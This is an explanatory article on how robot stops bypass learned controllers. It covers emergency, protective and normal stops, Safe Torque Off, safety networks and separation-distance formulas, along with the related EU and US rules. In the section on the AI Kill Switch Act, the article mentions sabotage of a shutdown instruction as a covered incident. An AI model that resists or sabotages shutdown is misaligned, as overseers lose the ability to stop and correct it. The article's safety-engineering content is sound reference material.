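# Hardware stops for AI-controlled robots, and the EU and US safety rules behind them

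## What is a hardware stop on a robot, and what is it independent of?

A hardware stop is the part of a robot system that halts dangerous motion without relying on the software that selects the robot's movements. Factories have long used such stops around arms that repeat programs written by engineers. The same kind of stop is now also used around robots run by a learned controller, which is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers cannot list every movement that such software might command, so the stop has to work whatever the command is.

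A hardware stop halts a robot independently of the learned controller that directs its movements. For example, a learned controller might use camera images to update the target position of a parcel-picking arm's gripper many times a second. If a parcel jams and a technician reaches in to free it, the learned controller may bring the arm to rest if the images show the hand and its training covered similar enough cases. The hardware stop instead uses a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the opening. When the technician's forearm interrupts the beams, a separate safety controller makes the motor drives stop the arm, whether the learned controller has recognized the hand, has crashed, or is still commanding full speed.

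### The layers of a robot

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in a manual for inspectors of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), divides a robot system into the arm, the control system, a hand-held teach pendant for programming, and a tool such as a gripper. The divisions inside the control system matter most for stops.

| Layer | Work it does | Part it plays in a protective stop |
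|---|---|---|
| Task planner or learned controller | Selects the next action and puts out target positions or speeds | None; the stop bypasses it |
| Motion controller | Turns targets into coordinated commands for every joint | None if power goes at once; in a controlled stop it may do the braking under supervision |
| Motor drives | Feed the motors the current that produces torque | Cut or reduce the torque |
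| Safety controller | Reads buttons, light curtains and speed monitors | Triggers the stop and blocks a restart |

Engineers sort stops into categories 0, 1 and 2 by whether and when they cut power to the robot's motors. Some stops involve the motion controller because the power stays on while the controller brings the robot to a halt.

A draft of the main industrial-robot standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) distinguishes a robot's control program from its task program. The control program is the built-in set of instructions that defines what the robot can do and how it responds, and users do not usually alter it. The task program contains the instructions for a particular job and comes from the user or the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working installation. A learned controller usually replaces the task program. The draft lists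 "using algorithm(s) with sensor data" among the ways to program a task, so a neural network that picks grasps from camera images fits that description. If the network commands joint torques directly, it also takes over some of the control program's functions.

OSHA defines a limiting device as one that stops all robot motion and is "independent of the control program and the application programs". Safety engineers had reasons to want this independence well before robots had learned controllers. OSHA describes conventional robots in which the running program calls another with a different speed or position, which surprises workers nearby. OSHA says artificial intelligence that adjusts a robot's programming in response to sensor input can add further hazards.

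### Safety functions and kinds of stop

A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The ISO draft requires the increase in risk to be immediate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, does not, but it requires the function to serve a protective measure intended to eliminate or reduce a risk. In the parcel cell, stopping when an arm breaks the light curtain is a safety function under both definitions, and reading address labels correctly is not. The distinction matters in practice because, as OSHA notes, the safety-related parts of a control system face stricter design and testing requirements than the rest.

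The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops.

An emergency stop is triggered by a person to avert danger, typically with a red button. It backs up other safeguards and does not replace them, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. In the parcel cell, the technician's hand is already inside, so there may not be enough time.

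A protective stop starts automatically when a safeguard such as a light curtain or a speed monitor detects a problem. In one of OSHA's accident examples, a worker walked into a robot's space while it was running automatically, and the arm pinned the worker against a post. One possible cause OSHA lists is perimeter guarding that let a person enter without triggering a protective stop.

An operator uses a normal stop to halt the machine in everyday work, for instance at the end of a shift. The consultancy IBF Solutions points out that the 2025 standards require a safety function for this stop too, following the EU's older Machinery Directive.

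The law does not always use these names. An annex to the European edition of the standard, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN)'s *Robotics* (2025), pairs each clause with the legal requirement it serves, and it matches the clause on protective stops to a requirement that the Directive calls "operational stop". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers complete installations, has the same three stops and adds a clause on stopping associated equipment, which in the parcel cell would include the conveyor.

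Engineers also want these stops to be deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same specified response within a known maximum time, even if the exact time varies. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) describes a safety system built around a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid that moved small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the input module adds 4 to 10, and the safety controller's program cycle adds 15 to 40. The stop command then travels by radio, with a reported delay of 30 to 39 milliseconds. Radio delay has no natural upper limit, so the system includes a watchdog timer, set to no more than 192 milliseconds, that brings the robot to a standstill if no valid message arrives in that time.

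### Three properties behind the phrase "kill switch"

"Kill switch" runs together three properties that a stop can have separately: a fixed response, a physical channel, and independence from the task software.

A fixed response needs no special hardware. A programmer could add a rule to the parcel robot's own software that halts the arm whenever a distance sensor reads less than half a metre. But the rule would run on the same computer as the learned controller, so it would stop working if that computer froze. The Siemens humanoid has a roughly similar obstacle stop, which runs on the robot and uses LiDAR (laser ranging). Ding and colleagues treat it as a useful extra and leave it out of their safety argument, because they have not established its independence, its reliability grade, or the share of its own dangerous faults that it would detect.

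A stop that uses a physical channel, meaning a wire, a relay or a contactor (a heavy-duty relay that disconnects the motors' supply), can still depend on software. If the red button's wire ends at an input of the computer that runs the learned controller, pressing the button stops the robot only if software reads that input and acts on it.

A stop is independent if no fault or odd behaviour in the task software can prevent it. It does not have to be hardwired from end to end. The Siemens cell, for example, has no external safety relays or contactors. A fail-safe programmable logic controller, an industrial computer built for safety work, evaluates the signals from the light curtain and the emergency button. It sends the stop as a message under PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers messages, checks them for corruption and times their arrival so that an ordinary network can carry them. Up to this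 point, the chain does not depend on the robot's own software.

The triggering of the stop is independent of the robot's software, but its execution is not. A program on the robot's ordinary onboard computer receives the stop message and passes the command to the software that keeps the robot balanced, because a walking robot without power falls over. Ding and colleagues measured this last stage at 0.3 to 1.0 seconds but could not certify it. A claim that a stop is "independent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which software the stop is independent of, and for which part of the path from trigger to motor.

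The word "hardware" is also used loosely, since modern stops rely heavily on software. The EU regulation defines a safety component as "a physical or digital component, including software", that serves a safety function and that a supplier sells separately. ISO's 2025 standard lists software-based limiting of a robot's motion alongside mechanical limiting. A mechanical limit can be a steel block that the arm runs into, while a software-based limit compares measured joint positions with a boundary and triggers a stop when the robot reaches it. Unlike with a learned controller, engineers specify this code's behaviour in full and can test it against that specification. OSHA notes that a third party can certify a robot's safety functions. Some of these functions are visible only in the robot's configuration display. OSHA suggests checking the checksum, a number computed from the safety settings,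 as a quick way to find out whether anyone has changed them.

One trade article appears to contradict this. In *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots*, Shida (2026) writes that safety functions on a teach pendant must be hardwired and cannot be touchscreen controls. The main examples are the emergency stop and the three-position enabling switch, which lets the robot move only while the operator holds it in the middle position; letting go or clenching stops the arm. Shida works in marketing for IDEC, which makes these switches. The requirement is reasonable for devices that a frightened person has to find and press, and it is compatible with using certified software later in the control chain. It would be too broad as a rule for every safety function, since the 2020 ISO draft lists a standard for cableless machine controls as a normative reference.

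In practice, a "hardware stop" is a stop that bypasses the task software and runs through some mix of wiring and certified code.

### Stopping a robot and shutting down a model

"Kill switch" can also mean the shutdown of an AI model. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) concerns that kind of shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the House on July 23, 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

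The bill would make certain companies keep the technical means to stop inference (running a model to produce outputs), cut off users, and shut a system down. It applies to companies that offer others AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to full shutdown.

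A protective stop acts on the torque in a robot's joints, usually within a second or so, and leaves the model running. The learned controller in the parcel cell may keep outputting target positions that no motor follows. Shutting down the model does not necessarily stop the arm. When the commands cease, the motion controller may hold the last position, finish the last movement or, in a badly designed system, continue at the last commanded speed. The bill also directs the Secretary to consider milder measures such as throttling inference, which could merely delay commands to an arm controlled by a remote model.

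The bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously using AI, so a robot could fall under the bill if the developer and the model met the cost and revenue tests. But the bill sets no requirements for motors, brakes or stopping times, so a company could have every capability in it and still sell a robot arm that does not stop when a person's hand is in its way.

### Laws, standards and certificates

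To tell whether the law itself requires a deterministic hardware switch for robots, one has to distinguish laws from standards. A law binds everyone it covers. The EU regulation sets mandatory health and safety requirements, and it applies directly in the member states without national legislation, as EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, explains. A standard is a technical document that experts write, and it is voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts it. CEN presents its edition of the robot standard as "one voluntary means" of conforming to the Machinery Directive, which the regulation repeals. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the product meets the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. In the United States, OSHA lists its binding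 rules separately from the industry's standards, and it notes that employers typically adopt the robot standard by writing it into their contract with the integrator.

A certificate is narrower than either. It is an assessor's statement that a particular product met particular requirements. The manufacturer affixes the CE marking to European machinery to indicate conformity, so the marking is not a certificate in this sense. A certificate for a part also does not cover the whole machine. Ding and colleagues built their external safety system entirely from certified components, but they explicitly do not claim certified safety for the complete humanoid.

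## How does a stop reach the motors without passing through the AI?

An emergency stop reaches a robot's motors through circuits separate from the learned controller. The stop signal and the controller's commands converge only at the last stage, in the drives that feed the motors or in switches on the supply lines. Suppose the technician in the parcel cell presses the red button while the learned controller is commanding full speed.

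### From the button to the brakes

The button contains two normally closed electrical contacts, which means that current flows through them until someone presses the button. Each contact is part of its own circuit, called a channel, which typically runs at 24 volts. When someone presses the button, the plunger directly forces both contacts open, so the stop does not depend on a spring that may have broken. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, lists this "direct opening action" as a requirement.

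Both channels lead to the safety controller or to a safety relay, a smaller unit that handles only this stop. Either device compares the two channels and triggers the stop if one or both lose their current. If only one does, a part has probably failed, so the device also blocks a restart until someone clears the fault.

Because a loss of current triggers the stop, the robot also stops if a forklift tears off the button's cable or the 24-volt supply fails. If a press instead sent current down the wire, a break could go unnoticed until someone pressed the button in an emergency and the arm kept moving. Engineers call the safer arrangement the closed-circuit current principle. Its drawback is that the robot stops needlessly whenever a connection works loose.

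The safety relay then has to remove the torque from the motors. The older method uses two contactors in series on the line that feeds the motors. Current from the safety relay holds both closed. When the current stops, springs open them, and either one can cut the power alone. Ding and colleagues describe a conventional Siemens emergency stop of this kind for comparison with their humanoid.

The newer way is Safe Torque Off (STO), a drive function that prevents a motor from producing torque, whatever the motion controller commands. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a report from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the mechanism. A typical drive converts the mains supply to direct current, then uses six transistors to switch this current on and off in a sequence that creates a rotating magnetic field,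 which turns the motor. A microprocessor calculates the sequence and sends it to the transistors as pulses through optocouplers, which carry signals across an electrical barrier as light. STO cuts the supply voltage to the optocouplers. The microprocessor may keep generating pulses, but none reach the transistors, so the learned controller's commands no longer affect the arm.

Werner and colleagues rule out interference or a damaged part producing a working pulse sequence by chance, because the sequence is too complex. The motor also needs one transistor from an upper group of three and one from a lower group to conduct at the same time. Some drives therefore use one channel to block the upper group and the other to block the lower, so that either channel alone removes the torque. A small remaining weakness is that if two particular transistors fail at once, the motor shaft can jerk by up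 to 180 degrees divided by the motor's number of magnetic pole pairs. The designer has to check whether that could hurt someone.

STO costs less than contactors and responds faster, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*. Werner and colleagues note that contactors also delay restarting, because the drive has to recharge its internal circuit after the mains supply is cut. But STO leaves dangerous voltages on the motor terminals, so anyone repairing the wiring needs a separate isolating switch. The name describes a result that different circuits can achieve. The robot maker Epson's manual page *Safe Torque OFF (STO)* uses it for a function that opens a relay and disconnects the motors' power.

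A signal to the drive's ordinary "enable" input also stops the pulses, but it goes through the microprocessor in a single channel. Werner and colleagues say that such a stop can reach at most Performance Level b, the second-lowest of five reliability grades, and that most machine applications need a higher one. *Safe torque off function*, from a manual for ABB drives, warns that the safety data for this two-channel function do not apply unless the installer uses both channels.

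A joint without torque coasts, and gravity can pull a raised arm down. Brakes on the joints prevent this. Springs press each brake closed, and a current holds it open during normal work, so a power failure also applies the brake. A drive function called Safe Brake Control can apply it when Safe Torque Off (STO) removes the motor's torque. Some brakes can stop a moving load, while others can only hold a load that is already at rest, so the designer has to know which kind the arm has.

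### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Cutting the torque immediately is not always the quickest way to stop an arm. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2016), a standard for the electrical equipment of machines (IEC 60204-1), defines three categories of stop. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches these categories to functions defined in IEC 61800-5-2, a standard for drives.

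| Stop category | What happens to the power | Drive function | When it suits an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes at once | Safe Torque Off (STO) | The arm is slow or light, or its drives may be faulty |
| 1 | Stays on for braking, then goes | Safe Stop 1 (SS1) | The arm is fast or carries a heavy load |
| 2 | Stays on during and after braking | Safe Stop 2 (SS2) | The arm must hold its exact position and then continue |

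In a category 0 stop without brakes, the machine keeps moving until friction stops it. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) adds that a sudden loss of power can throw the parts of a machine out of sync. In an arm, the joints may coast at different rates and carry the gripper off its planned path. Category 0 still has the advantage of not relying on the motion controller.

A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake, which can bring a fast arm to rest sooner and along a controlled path, but the equipment doing the braking may itself be faulty. In the simplest version of Safe Stop 1, a timer triggers STO after a fixed delay. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* describes how to do this with a safety relay that disconnects after a delay. Nothing checks during the delay that the motor is slowing down, and Werner and colleagues point out that a faulty drive could even accelerate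 it. If braking failed completely, an arm moving at 2 metres per second would travel a metre during a half-second delay before STO took effect.

Another version monitors the deceleration and triggers STO as soon as the motor fails to slow as it should. Werner and colleagues consider this version essential for an unbalanced sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could break loose if the drive accelerated it. The same reasoning applies to a robot arm moving fast near people.

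After a category 2 stop, the motors hold the arm in position under power, and a function called Safe Operating Stop checks that it stays there. If the arm moves further than a set distance, this triggers STO. A machine tool can use this kind of stop while someone measures a half-finished part, because cutting the power would lose the exact position. In the parcel cell, the arm could pause with a parcel in its gripper and then resume.

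An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers, while a stop category describes how the machine comes to rest. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls treating the two as the same a common misconception. An emergency stop can be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, but not category 2. Werner and colleagues treat the run-down time, from the trigger to standstill, as the deciding factor. A protective stop has more options, and in their examples, opening a guard can trigger a stop of any category.

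### Reset and the enabling switch

An emergency-stop button must latch, meaning it stays pressed after the person lets go. This requirement is still current, as IEC (2026) has just issued a new edition of its standard for latching stop buttons and trip wires. ISO 13850 also requires the stop command to stay in force until someone resets it by hand at the place where the stop began. Werner and colleagues explain that this person can then check whether the danger zone is clear.

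The reset must not restart the arm. It only permits a restart, which takes a separate, deliberate action. This is especially important with a learned controller, which may have kept sending target positions during the stop. If the reset restored torque immediately, the arm could lurch towards the latest target while the technician was still at the button.

*Example Applications* (2017), from a General Electric manual, shows a circuit that applies this rule. Power returns only after someone has unlocked the emergency button, feedback from the contactors has confirmed that both are open, and someone has pressed and released the start button. Because the button must be released, one that has jammed in the pressed position cannot start the machine. But according to the manual, wiring the feedback circuit differently makes an automatic start possible, so compliance with the rule depends on the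 installer as well as the device.

Technicians sometimes have to work next to an arm that still has power, for instance to correct a gripping position. The technician then holds a three-position enabling switch, usually on the teach pendant. Letting go or clenching stops the arm, because a startled person may do either. Werner and colleagues equate the fully pressed position with an emergency stop. If a machine has a two-position switch, which stops it only on release, they require an emergency-stop button nearby. With both types of switch, movement must also require a separate command, not just the enabling switch.

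Besides the switch, the EU's Machinery Directive requires reduced risk while safeguards are suspended, for example through a speed limit, and no action on the machine's sensors may set off a dangerous movement. Werner and colleagues are referring to conventional sensors that detect a workpiece and start the next production step. A learned controller that reacts to camera images raises the same problem more broadly, because a hand in front of the camera could prompt a movement. One solution is to disconnect the learned controller from the motion controller while the technician is working.

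### What happens when a part fails

An electric arc can weld a contactor's contacts shut. If one of the two contactors has welded when the technician presses the button, the other still opens and the arm stops. But if the second one also welded, nothing would be left to cut the power. Each contactor therefore has a feedback contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that cannot close while a main contact is stuck. The safety relay checks this feedback before a restart, so the arm stays off until someone replaces the contactor. Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) explains that the relays inside a safety relay have the same kind of mechanical link.

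A **cross-short** occurs when the wires of the two channels touch, for example because the cable between the button and the safety controller has chafed. A press still stops the arm, because it opens both contacts. But if one contact later sticks closed, its current will reach both inputs through the short, and the safety controller will not register the press. To find the short before that happens, many safety controllers briefly interrupt the current in each channel at different times. In an intact cable, only that channel's input registers the gap. If there is a short, current from the other channel fills the gap, and the safety controller stops the robot. The General Electric circuit includes this kind of detection.

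If the computer that runs the learned controller and the motion controller freezes, the arm may keep moving. The stop button can still stop it, because neither of the button's channels passes through that computer. A category 0 stop works as usual, but a category 1 stop may not brake the arm properly at first, because the frozen motion controller cannot guide the braking. A drive that monitors the deceleration then switches to STO almost at once, while a drive that uses a timer switches only after its set delay. *Safety application examples*, another ABB manual, describes a safety controller that checks that the drive stops within a set time.

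Two channels help only if the first fault is found before a second one occurs. Some faults in a drive's shut-off paths appear only when the stop acts, and months may pass between stops. Drives or safety controllers therefore need to test these paths regularly. Where a test would interrupt production, the drive standard allows intervals from a day to a year, depending on the reliability grade and the circuit. Werner and colleagues add that if a test is overdue, the control system must prevent the machine from running.

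### Stops over a network or by radio

A mobile robot cannot trail a cable back to the stop button, and a long production line would need a lot of wiring. Safety protocols such as PROFIsafe therefore send the stop signal over an ordinary network. Engineers treat the network as a "black channel", which means they assume it may lose, repeat, delay or corrupt messages and put all the checks for these errors in the devices at either end.

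Each message carries a sequence number, which lets the receiver detect missing or repeated messages, and a checksum, which no longer matches if interference has altered the contents. The sender transmits continually, even when there is nothing to report, and every valid message restarts the receiver's watchdog timer. If valid messages stop arriving, the timer runs out and triggers a stop, just as a broken wire does in the button's circuit.

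A shorter timer setting reduces how far the robot travels after the connection fails, but it also causes needless stops when there is brief interference. At the Siemens cell's limit of 192 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel about 19 centimetres before the watchdog reacted. Ding and colleagues kept their humanoid within range of a single radio access point, which avoids the delay of switching between access points and allows a shorter setting.

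Ding and colleagues also tested connection failures by switching off the access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired link and stopping the safety controller, with three trials of each. The humanoid came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. They say that this matches the watchdog time plus the robot's stopping time, although the slowest trial took about a tenth of a second longer than the upper figures for those two times combined. Twelve successful trials show that the mechanism works but are too few to estimate how rarely it fails. The team has yet to measure needless stops or tolerance to lost messages.

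The protocol protects the message only until it reaches the receiver. A certified PROFIsafe receiver needs safety-rated hardware, and the humanoid's onboard computer isn't safety-rated. On an arm or a wheeled robot, a certified receiver can trigger STO directly, without going through balancing software.

### From hard-wired to programmable stops

NFPA 79 is the National Fire Protection Association's US standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machinery. Before 2002, according to Control Design, it in effect required emergency stops to use relay logic and separate safety wiring, so a stop that used software or a network would have broken the rules.

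The 2002 edition allowed programmable systems, but only as an exception. *lets talk e stops*, a discussion on a forum for control engineers, reproduces the clauses. A category 0 emergency stop still had to have "only hardwired electromechanical components". The exception allowed electronic logic, in hardware or software, and communication networks if they met certain fault requirements and were listed (approved by a testing organization) for this purpose. Even then, an electromechanical part such as a contactor had to make the final cut in the power. A drive that only blocked its own pulses would not have met that condition. Automation World reports that the same edition also allowed category 1 emergency stops, whereas previously only category 0 had been allowed.

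A year later, Control Design found that many American customers still specified hard-wired circuits. Supporters of programmable systems pointed to simpler wiring, better fault diagnosis and easier changes to a production line. Tom Tomack, an engineering manager at the packaging-machine builder Klockner Bartelt, saw the ease of change as a weakness, because it also makes unauthorized changes easier. With relays, he said, there is "no external means of changing it". His objection still applies now that engineers can connect safety controllers to factory networks.

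Programmable systems keep the second channel. Automation World wrote that the revised standards no longer required redundant circuitry, but a safety controller contains much of that redundancy itself. Control Design describes many internal test points and output circuits that each have several switches, any of which can interrupt the current. Thomas Pilz, then head of the American branch of the safety company Pilz, stressed that the need for duplicate devices depends on the risk, not the technology.

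According to Automation World, European companies had pioneered much of this technology during the previous decade. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2000) combines the fourth edition of the international standard, IEC 60204-1, published in 1997, with an amendment from 1999. The fifth edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2005), explicitly covers programmable electronic equipment, although that general scope does not by itself determine what equipment an emergency stop may use. The sixth edition, which replaced it in October 2016 and was amended in 2021, added requirements for machines with electronic motor drives. It also revised the clause on control functions to cover Safe Torque Off and emergency stops, so the main electrical standard for machines now explicitly covered a stop inside the drive's electronics.

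## What triggers a stop when nobody presses the button?

An automatic safeguard stops a robot when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, such as when a gate opens, a person or object enters a monitored area, or the arm moves too fast, too far or with too much force. The safety controller then triggers a protective stop, which reaches the motors by the same route as a press of the emergency stop button. The controller does not need to distinguish a forearm from a broom handle in a light beam.

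| Safeguard | What it measures | Fixed limit | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocked gate | Whether the gate is closed | Any opening that moves the switch | Protective stop |
| Light curtain | Whether light reaches each receiver | An object at least as thick as the curtain's rated resolution | Protective stop |
| Laser scanner | Distance to the nearest surface in each direction | A surface inside a configured zone | Slower movement in an outer zone, protective stop in an inner one |
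| Speed monitor | Speed of the joints or the tool | A set speed, such as 250 mm per second | Protective stop |
| Position monitor | Joint angles or tool position | A configured boundary | Protective stop |
| Force monitor | Joint torque or contact force | A value derived from what the body can tolerate | Protective stop |

A robot cell can protect people with scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence, as Nelson Shea explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group on these standards and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots, adds that the 2011 standard for the robot itself required only a few safety functions. The 2025 edition requires more than 20, and every manufacturer had gaps to fill when it came out.

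An interlocked gate is the simplest of these safeguards. A switch on the frame opens its contacts when the gate moves, and the loss of current stops the arm. Somebody can still step through while the arm is slowing down, so a gate with only a switch has to stand some distance from the arm. A gate with guard locking has a bolt that keeps it shut until the danger has passed.

A light curtain leaves the opening clear, which suits a cell where people often reach in. A laser scanner sweeps a beam and times the reflections, so it can monitor a floor area of almost any shape.

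### How far away the safeguard has to be

A light curtain helps only if the arm stops before the person reaches it. ISO 13855 is the standard for positioning such safeguards, and its 2010 edition calculates the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C

S is the distance between the safeguard and the danger, and K is the speed at which a person or hand approaches. T is the time from when the safeguard reacts until the dangerous movement ends. C is how far a hand can get past the safeguard before it reacts.

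Suppose the parcel arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, including the delays in the light curtain and the safety controller, and the curtain detects anything at least 30 mm thick. For a curtain with a resolution of up to 40 mm, C is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the resolution in millimetres. In this example, C is 8 × 16 = 128 mm. This distance allows for fingers that slip between the beams before a thicker part of the hand interrupts one.

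The designer must first assume a hand speed of 2,000 mm per second, which gives 600 + 128 = 728 mm. Because the result is more than 500 mm, the standard permits a second calculation at a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second. This gives 480 + 128 = 608 mm, so the curtain has to be at least 61 cm from the nearest point the arm can reach. A curtain with a resolution of 14 mm would reduce C to zero and the distance to 500 mm, the minimum at the slower speed.

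At walking speed, every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the distance needed. If worn brakes lengthen the stop from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, a curtain at 608 mm is 160 mm too close, even though the curtain still works. The 2010 edition therefore recommends monitoring the brakes or checking them regularly.

The formula also shows why engineers want a stop to be deterministic. T has to cover the slowest stop at the highest speed and heaviest load the learned controller could command. Without a known maximum for T, no distance is certain to be enough. The 2010 edition gives unpredictable stopping performance as an example of when designers cannot apply the formula.

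The current edition dates from November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. DDS replaces C and is the greatest distance a person can reach over, under or through the safeguard. Z adds allowances for factors such as measurement errors, stray reflections and weakening brakes. For T, the designer takes the highest of ten measurements or adds up the response times and a tolerance.

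The parcel cell's 608 mm distance is probably still correct if nobody can reach further over or under the light curtain than through it and no allowance applies. *3D detection zone* (2026), a guidance sheet from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), gives the new formula for resolutions between 40 and 55 mm. That formula starts at 208 mm, exactly where the old one ends, which suggests that the rule for finer curtains has not changed.

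Coarser sensors require a much longer safety distance. DGUV gives the example of a camera system above a robot that also takes 0.3 seconds to stop. If the system can detect objects 55 mm thick, it will detect an upper arm, so the calculation only has to allow for a forearm and hand reaching through, and the distance is 973 mm. If it can only detect objects at least 70 mm thick, it might miss the whole arm, and the distance rises to 1,450 mm.

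The standard's approach speeds, 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 for hands, have some experimental support. DGUV's researchers confirmed them in a test with 20 volunteers who did assembly work beside a virtual robot. But neither edition covers running, jumping or falling, so a technician who trips could reach the arm before it stops. The new edition also applies only to people aged 14 and over. Where children might be present, the 2010 edition required using the faster speed and adding at least 75 mm to the distance, which would bring the parcel cell's minimum to 803 mm.

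People can also get around a safeguard. When DGUV's researchers asked 43 pupils aged 14 or over to crawl under an invisible detection zone, 41 managed it at 300 mm and only one at 200 mm. The 2010 edition allowed the lowest beam to be 300 mm above the floor. In Controls Drives Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze says the new edition lowers this to 200 mm and limits the gap between beams to 400 mm. The top beam stays at 900 mm, so a barrier that detects people walking in now needs at least three beams, whereas two could be enough before. North American designers use a separate standard, ANSI B11.19, which SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) says has equivalent requirements.

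### Limits on the robot's own movement

A light curtain around the cell does little to protect a technician already standing beside the arm, but safety-rated limits on the arm's speed, position and force can help.

Reduced speed is one such limit. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists it among the mandatory safety functions, with a maximum of 250 mm per second. An arm at that speed travels at most 75 mm during a 0.3-second stop, while one at 2 metres per second could travel 600 mm.

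DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) recommends position limits to keep the arm away from people's heads and necks, where it could do the most harm. The guide explains that a force limit normally needs a speed limit too, because the arm keeps moving after contact until it reacts, and the faster it moves, the harder it presses in that time.

### Keeping a distance

Some robots work in the same space as people. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, set out the rules for this, and ISO 10218-2 absorbed most of them in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and finds that the 2011 version named four methods of collaboration without explaining how to implement them.

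The new edition details three methods: guiding the arm by hand, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The fourth used to be a monitored stop, in which the arm stays still but powered while a person is near. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) note in *New standards for industrial robots* that this no longer counts as a collaborative capability, although Hartmann and colleagues list monitored standstill among the newly defined safety functions.

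The standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be collaborative. For example, a light, slow arm is still dangerous if it is holding a knife.

Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm move at full speed when nobody is near, slows it as a person approaches, and stops it before they can touch. The distance between them must never fall below a protective separation distance, and a mandatory annex sets out how to calculate it. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns this rule into a speed limit for the robot. While the arm reacts and brakes, the person keeps walking and the arm keeps moving, and both movements have to fit into the present distance d with a margin M to spare:

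d ≥ h × (T + v/a) + v × T + v²/(2a) + M

Here h is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed towards the person, T is the reaction time and a is the robot's deceleration. The first term is how far the person walks. The next two are how far the arm moves before and during braking.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and that the robot arm reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, with a margin of 25 cm. Under these assumptions, the arm may approach at 1.4 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away and at 0.56 metres per second when they are 1 metre away. It must be stationary when the person is 49 cm away.

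This method needs sensors that can detect an intrusion and reliably locate a person. Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people, following a 2022 technical specification. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 defines a similar function, called speed and separation control, which can change the machine's path and its speed.

### Limiting the force of contact

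Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person but restricts how hard. ISO 10218-2 distinguishes transient contact, in which the arm bumps a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part against something. An annex gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. The annex is only informative, meaning it is not binding, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the main text now requires measuring the contact.

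Under DGUV's 2017 guide, the application fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. A sharp corner can cause pain with little force because the contact area is small, and a padded arm can push hard enough to damage deeper tissue even when the pressure is low at every point.

Ferraro and colleagues give sample limits for the weakest category of robot, Class I. Its moving parts may weigh at most 10 kg, move at most 250 mm per second and press with at most 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. The robot must be physically unable to exceed these limits, even without a safety function. In a University of Mainz study, 50 newtons was below the onset of pain for every part of the body tested. Applied over the standard's smallest test area, 0.5 square centimetres, that force produces 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is also below the pain threshold.

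Most robots are stronger than this and need a monitored speed limit to keep the force down. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* derives one by treating the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact. If F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the spring and m the combined effective mass, the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(m × k), with 1/m = 1/(robot's mass) + 1/(body part's mass)

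If the limit on contact force is 50 newtons, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg may move at about 25 cm per second when it could hit a hand weighing 0.6 kg. This uses DGUV's stiffness for a hand, 75 newtons per millimetre. If the hand is resting against a table and cannot move away, only the arm's mass counts, and the speed drops to about 8 cm per second. A 20 kg parcel in the gripper would lower that to less than 4 cm per second, even without counting the force from the motors. DGUV therefore considers heavy, angular workpieces unsuitable for this method.

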